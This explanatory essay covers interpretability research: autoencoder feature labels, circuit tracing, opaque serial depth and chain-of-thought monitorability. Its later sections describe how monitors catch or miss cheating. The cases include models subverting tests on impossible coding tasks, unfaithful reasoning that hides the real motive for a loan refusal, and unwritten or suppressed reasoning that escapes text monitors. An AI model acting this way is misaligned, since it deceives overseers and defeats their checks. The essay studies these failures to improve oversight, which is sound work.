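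3. Entropy of the scores over the top 100 tokens, which is low if the feature mainly affects one or a few of them.

A feature passes if it meets a cut-off on all three. One that passed in Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, favours "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled", and another favours words for "your" in several languages. The scores have no natural gap between good and bad, so Liu and Deng set each cut-off at the median for one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, and also tried other percentiles. The average share of features that passed on the output side was:

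| Cut-off | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (25th percentile) | 50.4% | 50.5% | 33.4% |
| Median | 24.0% | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| Strict (75th percentile) | 9.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% |

Labels do not necessarily fail for the other three quarters. The share that passes depends on the cut-off. If half of a layer's features pass each measure, at most half can pass all three, and only an eighth would if the measures were independent. A feature with an accurate label may also fail because it acts on later layers instead of directly on the next token. Finding out how often labels fail would require predicting from each label what should change when the feature is removed, then removing it and comparing. Liu and Deng did not do this, so their results do not show how often labels fail.

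The results do show that a feature can have a clear trigger without a clear effect, or the reverse. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, many features in the early layers respond to a recognisable group of input tokens, but almost none favour a recognisable group of output tokens. Towards the end of the model this pattern reverses, and more than half of the features in the final layer favour a recognisable group of output tokens.

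Liu and Deng also removed features while the models were running, by subtracting cᵢwᵢ from the activations. Removing a feature that had passed changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. A change of 0.8 roughly doubles or halves a token's odds. For comparison features that had failed all three measures, the median change was 0.02 to 0.13. This comparison is biased towards the passing features, because each test used the passing feature's top token and the text on which that feature was most active. The comparison feature only had to be active on that text. When Liu and Deng measured the change across the whole vocabulary, the passing features still had much larger effects. That measure removes the bias from the choice of token, but not from the choice of text.

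Features that don't favour particular tokens may instead affect attention, the part of a transformer that copies information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads. A head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for every token it can copy from, then copies most from the tokens whose keys best match the query. Adding wᵢ to a token's activations can change that token's query, its key or both.

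Liu and Deng simulated this matching between features and called a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, more than 95% of its attention went to ten features. This was true of 54% of features in Gemma-2-9B and 10% in Llama-3.1-8B. The simulation is artificial because it computes attention over every feature in the dictionary, whereas only a small fraction are active in a real run. But in every layer tested, removing query specialists from real runs changed the predicted head's attention more than removing comparison features did, by a median factor of at least 43. A label written from texts does not show that a feature has this role.

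### Readable features in random networks

A high label score might still seem to be evidence that a feature is one of the network's own working parts. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training autoencoders on networks that had learned nothing. They used Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, in several versions:

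- the trained model
- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained input and output vectors for tokens left in place
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector every time a token occurred, so that no token had a consistent vector.

A language model wrote a label for each of 100 features from each autoencoder, then used the label to judge whether the marked words in a text had activated the feature. In the larger models, the scores for the randomised networks were close to those for the trained network. The control scored near chance.

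A short calculation suggests why random networks can have readable features. Suppose an activation x is a sum of a few concept vectors, x = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂, where z₁ and z₂ are the amounts of each concept. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W produces

Wx = z₁(Wv₁) + z₂(Wv₂)

The same two amounts are still there, but along new directions, and an autoencoder can look for those directions. Heap and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation. Another is that random layers make activations sparser than their input. Heap and colleagues do not settle which effect matters more.

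A randomised network predicts text very badly, so it has no learned skill to understand. Its features are still readable because they track something in the text. A good label is therefore evidence that the variable has a meaning a person grasps (premise 1 of the argument for understanding), but not that the network learned to compute the variable or uses it.

Trained networks do have different features from randomised ones. Heap and colleagues found that features in the randomised networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers. The gap in label scores between trained and randomised networks was also wider in the smallest models, and earlier work on chess games had found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues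 therefore conclude that the score fails to capture a real difference. They do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing from training.

Korznikov and colleagues used a trained network and randomized the autoencoder instead. In one version, they gave each output vector wᵢ a random starting direction and kept its cosine similarity to that direction at 0.8 or higher. The mean label score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder. This version was also about as good for editing facts, such as changing the country a model associates with Paris without changing the language it associates with the city.

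But a cosine of 0.8 is a loose restriction. A vector can meet it with 0.8 units of its random direction and 0.6 units of a learned direction at right angles to it, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so training can still change a vector a good deal within the limit. Stricter versions did worse. With completely random output vectors, the editing score was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the normal autoencoder. With random detecting vectors, only about 30% of features had a label score above 0.7. Training evidently adds something to features, but less than researchers had assumed from the standard scores.

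### What the dictionary leaves out

Even if every label were correct, the features would not contain everything the network uses. The later layers receive the original activation a, not the reconstruction â, so the error e also reaches the output. This bypass violates premise 3, that the output depends on the input only through the readable variables.

Researchers usually report the error as a share of variance. The best autoencoder that Korznikov and colleagues describe explained 85% of the variance in the activations, leaving 15% outside the dictionary. That share is a poor measure of how much the rest matters. Suppose an activation has two independent parts, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. A dictionary that captures only the larger part explains 100/101 of the variance, or about 99%. If the next layer multiplies the larger part by 0 and the smaller part by 5, its output depends entirely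 on the missing 1%.

Rare concepts are probably more likely than common ones to end up in an autoencoder's error. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations by adding together a few of 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. Unlike real concepts, these features occurred independently of one another, but the reason for the result probably carries over, since training to rebuild activations rewards an autoencoder most for capturing whatever occurs most often. An auditor looking for rare behaviour may therefore find that the relevant concept has no feature.

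The error e also complicates interventions. Subtracting cᵢwᵢ to remove a feature leaves e in place, and if e contains information about the same concept, later layers can still use it. The network may therefore use the concept even if removing the feature has little effect.

### Tracing features through the network

Several groups have tried to read the combiner itself. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a method at the AI company Anthropic that draws a graph of how features lead to a particular next token. They began with the transformer's multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. In place of these they trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts an MLP's output instead of rebuilding its input. A feature in one layer can contribute to the predicted output of that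 layer and all later ones:

ŷˡ = W¹→ˡc¹ + W²→ˡc² + … + Wˡ→ˡcˡ

Here cˡ is the list of features in layer l, and each matrix W converts the features of one layer into a contribution to the MLP output ŷˡ. Substituting these predictions for the real MLPs gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer test model, the largest replacement chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the two models probably agree more often on easy tokens.

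Half is too low for explaining individual outputs, so Ameisen and colleagues built a corrected version for each prompt. They added every prediction error back in as a fixed quantity, which the graph shows as an error node. They also froze the attention patterns, which record the tokens each head copied from, at their original values. The corrected model reproduces the original's activations and output exactly on that prompt. It is also simple enough to trace, because the input to each feature is now a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. If feature s has activity cₛ and the connection from s to t has weight wₛₜ, then s contributes cₛwₛₜ to the input of t.

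In one example, the model completed the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows three main paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features that promote the first letter of each word, to features that promote "DAG". A full graph can have millions of connections. Pruning usually removes nine tenths of the nodes and about 20% of the explained behaviour, but often leaves hundreds of nodes, which researchers sort into groups by hand.

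The match is exact because the errors are added back, so it does not mean that the graph explains everything. Error nodes have no incoming connections, so a path traced back from the output ends when it reaches one. In one example graph, paths from the prompt through features accounted for 61% of the influence on the output, and error nodes accounted for the rest.

Each graph also covers only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected model to an approximation of a function around a single point, which can become inaccurate further from that point. Systems that write a new rule for every applicant pose the same difficulty, because a person can follow each decision without knowing how decisions vary from one applicant to the next. The weights between features apply to all prompts, but they are often hard to interpret because many reflect interference between unrelated features.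 Ameisen and colleagues could interpret them for the narrow task of adding two numbers below 100, where they found features that act like entries in a table. One such feature responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and promotes answers ending in 5.

To check the graphs, they changed features in the original network and compared the results with the graphs' predictions. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. One layer after a change, the original and corrected models had moved in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they diverged considerably over later layers. In a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the same group reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

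Freezing attention leaves out why a head copied from one token and not another, which is sometimes the main thing to explain. When Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the original graph shows only that information came from the earlier "Sally". Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of this gap. A head's score for copying from one position to another depends on the activations at both, so they could split it into pairs of features:

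score = Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢ c′ⱼ (wᵢᵀQwⱼ) + terms for constants and errors

Here cᵢ is the activity of feature i at the position receiving the information, c′ⱼ is the activity of feature j at the position supplying it, and Q is a matrix belonging to the head. Every term in the double sum multiplies two variables, so each is a pairwise interaction, which a points card cannot contain.

Kamath and colleagues used this to study how Haiku answers whether a banana is yellow. They had expected the model to work out a banana's colour and then compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. Some heads responded when the features for the fruit and the colour matched, and others when they clashed. Weakening a "yellow" feature and strengthening a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". A list of active features, however well labelled, would not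 have shown that the answer depended on whether two of them matched.

This method explains a head's scores but only partly explains where it copies from, because positions compete and a high score has little effect if another position scores higher. Finding the important competitors still takes manual inspection. Errors can also hide the earlier steps. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues traced the answer to "correct answer" features on the option "1945", but error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens that had activated those features. To separate the contributions of different heads, they used autoencoders instead of transcoders, because the alternatives they tried left larger errors. As a result, the steps through the MLPs were no longer simple sums.

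*PolySAE*, by Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), adds interactions to the autoencoder itself. An ordinary autoencoder rebuilds an activation by adding up features, so it has two ways to represent "Starbucks". It can have a separate Starbucks feature, which hides any connection with stars or coffee, or it can add a "star" feature to a "coffee" feature, which gives the same result as a text that happens to mention both. PolySAE keeps the usual method for detecting features but adds terms for pairs and triples when rebuilding:

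â = d + Σ cᵢwᵢ + λ₂ Σ cᵢcⱼwᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σ cᵢcⱼcₖwᵢⱼₖ

The numbers λ₂ and λ₃ control how much the pairs and triples contribute. If both are zero, the model is an ordinary autoencoder. With a pair term, "star" and "coffee" together can point in a direction that neither has alone.

A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs and 730 billion triples, far too many to give each its own vector. PolySAE therefore builds all of them from a small number of shared components, often 64. Each component takes a weighted sum of the features and squares or cubes it. For two features with weights u₁ and u₂, the square is

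(u₁c₁ + u₂c₂)² = u₁²c₁² + 2u₁u₂c₁c₂ + u₂²c₂²

The middle term is the interaction, and the outer terms describe curvature in each feature. Koromilas and colleagues report that, across four language models, PolySAE features were about 8% better on average at recognising concepts in text, with similar reconstruction error. The strength of a learned interaction had almost no correlation (0.06) with how often the two features occurred together, so the interaction terms do not merely record co-occurrence.

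These terms describe how features combine to form an activation, not what later layers do with it. The function those layers compute is as opaque as before, though its inputs may be better described. The interactions also need to be interpreted, because every shared component mixes many features and has no label in advance.

A more radical approach is to train a network whose connections are few enough to read. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, counts such weight-sparse training among the methods that make a model interpretable by design. In November 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights were zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For each of a set of simple hand-made tasks, they deleted everything the task didn't need. In the small circuits that remained, many neurons corresponded to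 natural concepts, and people could follow the connections between them.

For those tasks, this comes closer to satisfying premise 4 than attribution graphs do, because a circuit covers a whole task instead of a single prompt. But a circuit for one task leaves the rest of the network unexplained. Making the weights sparser also made the models less capable, and the researchers struggled to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than commercial models have.

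### Uses that do not need the combiner

Peng and colleagues argue that autoencoders are valuable even though they have done badly in several large comparisons. In one study, on 113 tasks such as recognising the names of basketball players, classifiers that used autoencoder features did no better than classifiers that used the model's activations directly. In another, asking a model to mention a concept worked better than increasing the activation of the corresponding feature. After results like these, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave autoencoders a lower priority. Peng and colleagues point out that the researchers knew the concept beforehand in all these tasks, and they think autoencoders are more useful for finding unknown concepts.

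One example is a search for what makes people click on news headlines. An autoencoder turns each headline into a list of active features, and researchers look for the features that best predict clicks. A researcher may know the concept of surprise without having suspected that it helps predict clicks. The researchers don't need to know how the language model combines its features, because they are explaining readers' behaviour and use the model only to describe the headlines. They need only a label that accurately describes when a feature is active, which people can check against the headlines.

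Peng and colleagues also propose using autoencoders to look for unknown concepts that bias a model's outputs. Here the question is how the model itself behaves, so a feature that correlates with refusals is only a lead. A bank could test it by changing the relevant detail in a set of applications and seeing whether the decisions change. Such leads would help in situations like the pneumonia case, where a tester could have found the asthma effect by experiment but had to think of asthma first. The evidence comes from the experiment, so it holds even if the feature's label is imprecise or nobody can trace the feature through the network.

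Searching a sparse autoencoder's features cannot establish that a model does not use a concept. The search may miss the concept because it is rare and has no feature, because it is in the part of the model's activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, or because it affects decisions only in combination with something else. A bank that found no postcode feature in its model would still have to test whether postcodes change the model's decisions.

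## How much reasoning happens between the readable steps of a chain of thought

To understand how a language model uses its features, people have to trace them through every later layer. A chain of thought might spare them some of that work, because the model writes down intermediate results. But nobody can follow what happens in a forward pass, the single run through the layers that produces each token. How much a reader can learn from the text therefore depends partly on how much a model can work out in one pass.

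### Why long calculations have to appear in the text

Korbak and colleagues argued that a transformer can get a result back to its early layers only by writing it as text. The model can also look up its activations from earlier tokens, but each layer can look up only what the layers below it computed. When the model processes later tokens, a result from layer 20 is therefore available from layer 21 onwards, and it reaches layer 1 only if the model writes it down.

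Suppose a model has 30 layers and a calculation has 100 steps, each of which needs the previous result and takes a full layer. The model can complete 30 steps before it runs out of layers. To continue, it has to write down its intermediate result, which it must do at least three times before it finishes.

The argument applies only to calculations that a model has to do in order, and there are fewer of these than one might think. A person checking whether a list of 1,024 answers contains an odd number of "yes" answers would go down the list and keep track, which takes 1,023 steps. A network could combine the answers in 512 pairs at once, then combine the results in 256 pairs, and finish in 10 rounds. A model with a few dozen layers may therefore be deep enough to do this without writing anything. Complexity theorists believe that other problems, including some kinds of planning under uncertainty,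 have no such shortcut.

### Counting the steps between readable points

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) made this argument quantitative in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They describe the network as a circuit of very small operations rather than counting layers, because designers disagree about what a layer is and some layers do more sequential computation than others. Each operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number. The circuit's depth is the number of operations on the longest path through it. Operations that don't depend on each other's results can run at the same time, so adding n numbers in pairs has a depth of only log₂ n, rounded up.

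They then mark the points in the circuit that people can read, including the model's input and output. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that passes through no readable point on the way. Their worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

| Part of the network | Operations in sequence | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | multiply, apply ReLU | 2 |
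| Second hidden layer | multiply, add four numbers in two rounds, apply ReLU | 4 |
| Output | multiply, add four numbers in two rounds | 3 |
| Whole network | | 9 |

If people could read the second hidden layer, the opaque serial depth would fall from 9 to 6, because the longest unread stretch would then run from the input to that layer. Reading the first hidden layer instead would reduce it only to 7.

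Many circuits can compute the same function, and the definition uses the shallowest. It excludes enormous circuits, because otherwise one that stored the answer to every possible input would make any model look shallow. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound on the depth. For Google's open Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds from 4,490 for the smallest model (1 billion parameters) to 11,662 for the largest (27 billion). These depths count additions and multiplications, so a depth of 11,662 is far from 11,662 steps of reasoning in the ordinary sense.

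The bound for the largest model is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20. Other designs behave very differently. In the table below, L is the number of layers and D is the number of entries in an activation vector:

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows in proportion to | What happens when the text or hidden reasoning doubles in length |
|---|---|---|
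| Transformer that writes tokens | L(log T + log D) | rises slightly |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D | almost doubles if the text is long |
| Latent reasoning, with H hidden steps | LH(log T + log D) | roughly doubles |
| Unreadable memory that lasts between conversations | no fixed limit | depends on how often the model has updated the memory |

A recurrent network passes information from one token to the next within the same layer, so a calculation can continue across the whole text without moving up through the layers. In latent reasoning, the model feeds its final activations back into its first layer instead of writing a token. If a model as deep as the largest Gemma 3 took 1,000 of these hidden steps, the bound would be more than 11 million.

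### Which points count as readable

These numbers depend on which points somebody marks as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide whether a point is readable. One is to test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the point's contents alone. The other is to check whether training mainly pushed those contents towards human-written text. They admit that both leave much to judgement.

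Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a more definite standard. Writing for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, they count a point as readable if it meets three conditions:

1. The model learned to produce its outputs there by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
2. Virtually every possible output is a token that got its meaning from that training, or one with a plain assigned meaning, such as "end of text".
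3. Nobody has changed the model so that it treats those tokens as a code for another kind of data, such as its own activations.

They add that training must not adjust the tokens as if they were continuous quantities, the way it adjusts activations between layers, because this could give the tokens meanings that no person would recognise.

A developer can apply this standard before training a model, since it requires only the design, the training plan and the intended use. Its drawback is that tokens count as readable even if ordinary later training, such as reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, has made the chain of thought illegible. A low depth means that long serial calculations have to pass through tokens, but somebody still has to check whether people can understand those tokens. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that developers publish the depth alongside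 direct tests of the text.

DiffusionGemma, a language model from Google DeepMind, starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, instead of writing one token after another. Between revisions, it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, an average of the possible tokens' vectors, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives "approve" a probability of 60% and "refuse" 40%, the average is 0.6 times the vector for "approve" plus 0.4 times the vector for "refuse". A person who looks only at the current tokens would miss that the model still gave both words a substantial probability.

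*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculates the model's opaque serial depth in two ways. The bound is 608,016 if nothing between revisions counts as readable. That is 28.6 times the bound for the corresponding Gemma 4 model, which writes one token at a time. The bound falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma 4 bound, if the information passed between revisions counts as readable. The larger figure assumes all 48 revisions, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16.

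To find out which figure was more appropriate, they removed most of the information from the blends, keeping only the eight most probable tokens at each position or only tokens with a probability above 3%. Performance on coding, mathematics and science tests did not change. They also examined the tokens that remained when the model answered 800 prompts from real users. Most tokens above the 3% cut-off matched or resembled the final token at that position or a neighbouring one. The top eight included many that made no obvious sense, because late in the process the model was almost certain of one token and the other seven were arbitrary.

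This is good evidence that people can read most of what DiffusionGemma passes between revisions. But the reduced blends kept the exact probabilities of the remaining tokens, and those probabilities can carry more information than the tokens' names, like the scores in a leaking concept bottleneck model. The blends would probably not count as readable at all by Redwood's standard, since a mixture of several tokens is not itself a token with a meaning from human text. That standard concerns what a design would allow after further training, while Engels and colleagues tested what one trained model does. They warn that different training, including a large amount of reinforcement learning, could make the vectors of future models much harder to read.

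They also distinguish variable transparency, which means understanding snapshots of the computation, from algorithmic transparency, which means being able to reconstruct from those snapshots how the model reached its output. DiffusionGemma is less algorithmically transparent than an ordinary language model. Any token can change at any revision, and later text can influence earlier text, so the order of the words does not show the order of the reasoning. Opaque serial depth does not measure this difference. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a readable point is only a snapshot, and that an ordinary chain of thought often provides more because it sets out an argument in order.

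### Which steps change the answer

When a chain of thought does set out an argument, a reader may think she can see which sentences led to the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether the text supports such judgements. They measured a step's importance by its advantage, a quantity from reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the question with the text so far, and a is the next step. V(s) is the probability that the model will reach a particular answer if it continues from s, and Q(s, a) is that probability once it has also written a. Most of the study used the model's original answer, right or wrong, because the aim was to explain the model's behaviour.

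They estimated these probabilities by resampling. They cut the text off after a step, had the model continue from there 50 times, and counted how often it reached the original answer. Then they did the same after the next step.

In one response to a competition geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again. This didn't change the probability of its final answer. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the probability rose from about 52% to about 94%, measured over 50 continuations. The later sentence had led the model to a wrong sign in that point's position. Both sentences read like routine self-checking, and their wording doesn't show that the later one was much more important.

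If the true probability is 50%, an estimate from fifty continuations will typically be off by about 7 percentage points, and the difference between two such estimates by about 10. In a text with hundreds of steps, many would appear to matter by chance. Du and colleagues therefore looked for lasting jumps in the whole series of estimates. They counted a step as consequential only if there was at least a 95% probability that its jump exceeded 10 points.

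They applied the method to three Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on 180 problems from six mathematics tests. In the smallest model's responses, only about 2% of steps were consequential, and the share was even lower in its longer "thinking" mode.

One reason is that all the advantages in a text add up to the final probability minus the initial one, since each step starts from the probability the previous step ended with. If a model has a 95% chance of reaching its answer before it writes anything, its steps can add only 5 points in total, apart from rises and falls that cancel out. In 61% of responses in thinking mode, the probability of the correct answer stayed above 50% throughout, compared with 24% when the mode was off. Du and colleagues describe such problems as "effectively solved before the response begins".

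A step can be necessary for the answer and still have an advantage of zero, because the initial probability includes everything the model will write later. Suppose a model always multiplies 17 by 24 by writing 340 and 68 and then adding them. Wherever a researcher cuts the text off, the model continues to 408, so no step has any advantage. Yet the model might fail if it could not write the two intermediate numbers. Du and colleagues make the same point about logical expressions. An advantage of zero means that the model would probably have reached the answer from that point anyway, perhaps by writing an equivalent step.

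Du and colleagues next asked language models to judge from the text alone how much each step mattered. A judge scored high if it ranked the consequential steps above the others, and a random ranking would have scored about 0.02. The resampled estimates of each step's importance are noisy, so even a perfect judge could not score 1. To find a realistic ceiling, they used half of the continuations to predict the results from the other half. On problems similar to those used for training, the best judge without special training scored a ninth of this ceiling.

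Judges that they had trained for the task did better, but mostly on responses with a wrong answer:

| Response ended in | Trained judges' score | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| a wrong answer | 0.28–0.30 | about 0.6 |
| the correct answer | 0.065–0.10 | 0.51–0.64 |

Wrong answers may be easier partly because the consequential step is often the one that states the final answer, so a judge can learn to pick that step without understanding the argument.

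The sentences can be true even when the score is low. How much a step mattered depends on what the model would have written otherwise, and even an honest account of one line of reasoning would not include that. But a low score does mean that people should be careful about saying that a particular sentence produced the answer, or about rewarding a step during training because it looks important. The test of understanding used for the loan model requires a person to say which variables made the difference, and a reader of these chains of thought would often fail it. The models were small, and larger ones may differ, but it is also hard to know what a larger model would otherwise have written.

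### Legible, faithful and sufficient for a monitor

Readers can still learn a lot from a chain of thought without knowing which sentence mattered most. How much they can learn depends on three properties that people often confuse. A chain of thought is legible if the reader can understand its sentences, and faithful if it describes the reasoning that led to the answer. It is sufficient for a monitor if a person or program looking for something specific, such as cheating, can tell from the text whether it is there.

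Suppose a bank asks a language model whether to lend to the applicant in row 8 of the loan table, who has a steady income, no default and long residence. The prompt mentions that the branch manager would prefer a refusal, and the model refuses only for that reason. A monitor that can read only English checks whether the model based its decision on something other than the applicant's record.

| What the model writes before refusing | Legible | Faithful | Sufficient |
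|---|---|---|---|
| "The manager wants a refusal, so I will refuse." | yes | yes | yes |
| The same sentence in French | no | yes | no |
| "Long residence without a default suggests hidden debts." | yes | no | no |
| "This applicant meets every condition for approval." | yes | no | yes |

In the last row, the text does not mention the manager, but the refusal contradicts the text, so the monitor can tell that something else decided the case. The French example comes from *Monitoring Monitorability*, where Guan, Wang and colleagues use it to explain that sufficiency depends on the monitor as well as the text, since a monitor that knew French would have no difficulty.

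Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, observed the last row's pattern in trained models. They gave small language models questions with a suggested answer and tested whether a monitor could tell when the suggestion had changed the model's answer. In arithmetic problems, the written calculation sometimes led to one number while the model gave another, so monitors that read the calculations did better than monitors that saw only answers. In common-sense questions, the suggestion's influence was less clear from the text because several plausible arguments can support the same answer.

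The most consistent monitor in the study was a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input instead of text. It also worked on models that reason in unreadable vectors, which weakens the case that oversight must end when the text disappears. However, the researchers trained the probe on labelled examples of the behaviour they wanted to detect, whereas a person reading a chain of thought may notice a problem that nobody had thought to label.

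### How well monitors do

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI argue that a monitor usually needs only enough information to predict a particular property of a model's behaviour, not a faithful account of everything the model computed. They call the degree to which such prediction is possible "monitorability". OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarises their 13 evaluations, which cover 24 test environments.

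The main difficulty is knowing the right answer, because a researcher can't test whether a monitor detects cheating without knowing when the model cheated. The evaluations use three solutions:

- **Intervention:** researchers add something to the prompt, such as a hint, and compare the model's behaviour with and without it. The monitor should find signs of the hint in the reasoning when it has changed the behaviour.
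- **Process:** researchers choose problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of a few theorems. When the model answers correctly, the monitor should be able to find the method in the text.
- **Outcome:** researchers choose tasks where the result itself reveals the behaviour. If a coding task is impossible and the model's program still passes the tests, the model must have subverted them.

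The score is the share of bad cases the monitor flags multiplied by the share of innocent cases it doesn't flag. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and flagging everything gives 1 × 0 = 0. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading. If a model cheats in 10 of 1,000 runs, a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate, but its score is 0.

This score does not depend on how often a model cheats, so researchers can use it to compare models that cheat at different rates. For the same reason, a user can't tell from the score how far to trust an alarm. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 99% of honest runs scores 0.79, but in the same 1,000 runs it would raise about 8 correct alarms and 10 false ones.

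In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only the model's actions and final answers, even when the reasoning was all they saw. Monitors that saw everything generally did best. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning did not noticeably reduce monitorability in two of OpenAI's large training runs.

A smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. The smaller model uses more computing power overall and may be slightly less capable, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". Asking the model a follow-up question about its behaviour also made it easier to monitor, mostly because of the reasoning it wrote before replying.

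These results are compatible with those of Du and colleagues, because a monitor can detect cheating from one revealing passage anywhere in the text, without ranking the sentences by their effect. But monitors did very badly on one of OpenAI's evaluations, which used moral judgements from the Scruples collection to test whether models give in to a user's opinion.

Du and colleagues used the same collection in an experiment that may help to explain this. They gave a small model 100 cases in which most people thought the author was in the wrong, with and without a hint that the author was not. The hint raised the share of answers that agreed with it from 37% to 95%. The share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the hint to 15% with it. The hint seems to have determined most answers before the model wrote any reasoning, so there may have been little for a monitor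 to find. But OpenAI tested different models, so this is only a plausible explanation.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability is Trainable*, give a more general reason why monitors succeed at some tasks and fail at others. Training shapes the reasoning text to help the model reach a good answer, so the text may omit information that a monitor needs but the model didn't need to write. When they trained an open model with 120 billion parameters to reason more briefly, its monitorability on difficult science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Rewarding reasoning that carried more information about the output then recovered 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length.

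A language model rates the text on their scale, which combines how legible the text is with how fully it covers the reasoning needed for the output. The rater can notice a gap in the argument, but if the argument looks complete, it can't detect an unstated consideration that influenced the model that wrote it, such as the hidden debts in the loan example.

### Reasoning without writing

The case for reading a chain of thought is strongest when the model cannot do the task without it. Researchers can measure this by preventing a model from writing any reasoning and recording how hard a problem it can still solve. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) includes such measurements in its pre-release tests of models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying technical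 report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), reports the institute's finding that, without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For models the institute had tested earlier, the figure was at most about 6 minutes. Both figures estimate how hard the problems are for people, not how long the models took.

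Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* used a wider range of tasks, from 43 benchmarks. Without written reasoning, models such as GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take people about three minutes, and that length had doubled roughly every year since 2019. At that rate, going from 6 minutes to 40 would take almost three years. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different problems and compared the models with different people, but Astra's result looks like a jump. Since GPT-4, abilities with written reasoning have grown about twice as fast as abilities without it, and models still need the text for the hardest tasks they can do.

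Much of the increase seems to come from making models better in general. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without writing when their perplexity after pretraining is lower. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Reducing perplexity is the aim of pretraining, so developers cannot easily avoid improving unwritten reasoning as a side effect. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover argues that every leading company should publish how perplexity and unwritten reasoning are related in its models.

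The study also measured controllability, or how well a model follows instructions about what its written reasoning should contain. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase controllability. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their text. AISI found that recent models are better at leaving out specified content when told to, although they struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. Those tests used explicit instructions, so they do not show how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

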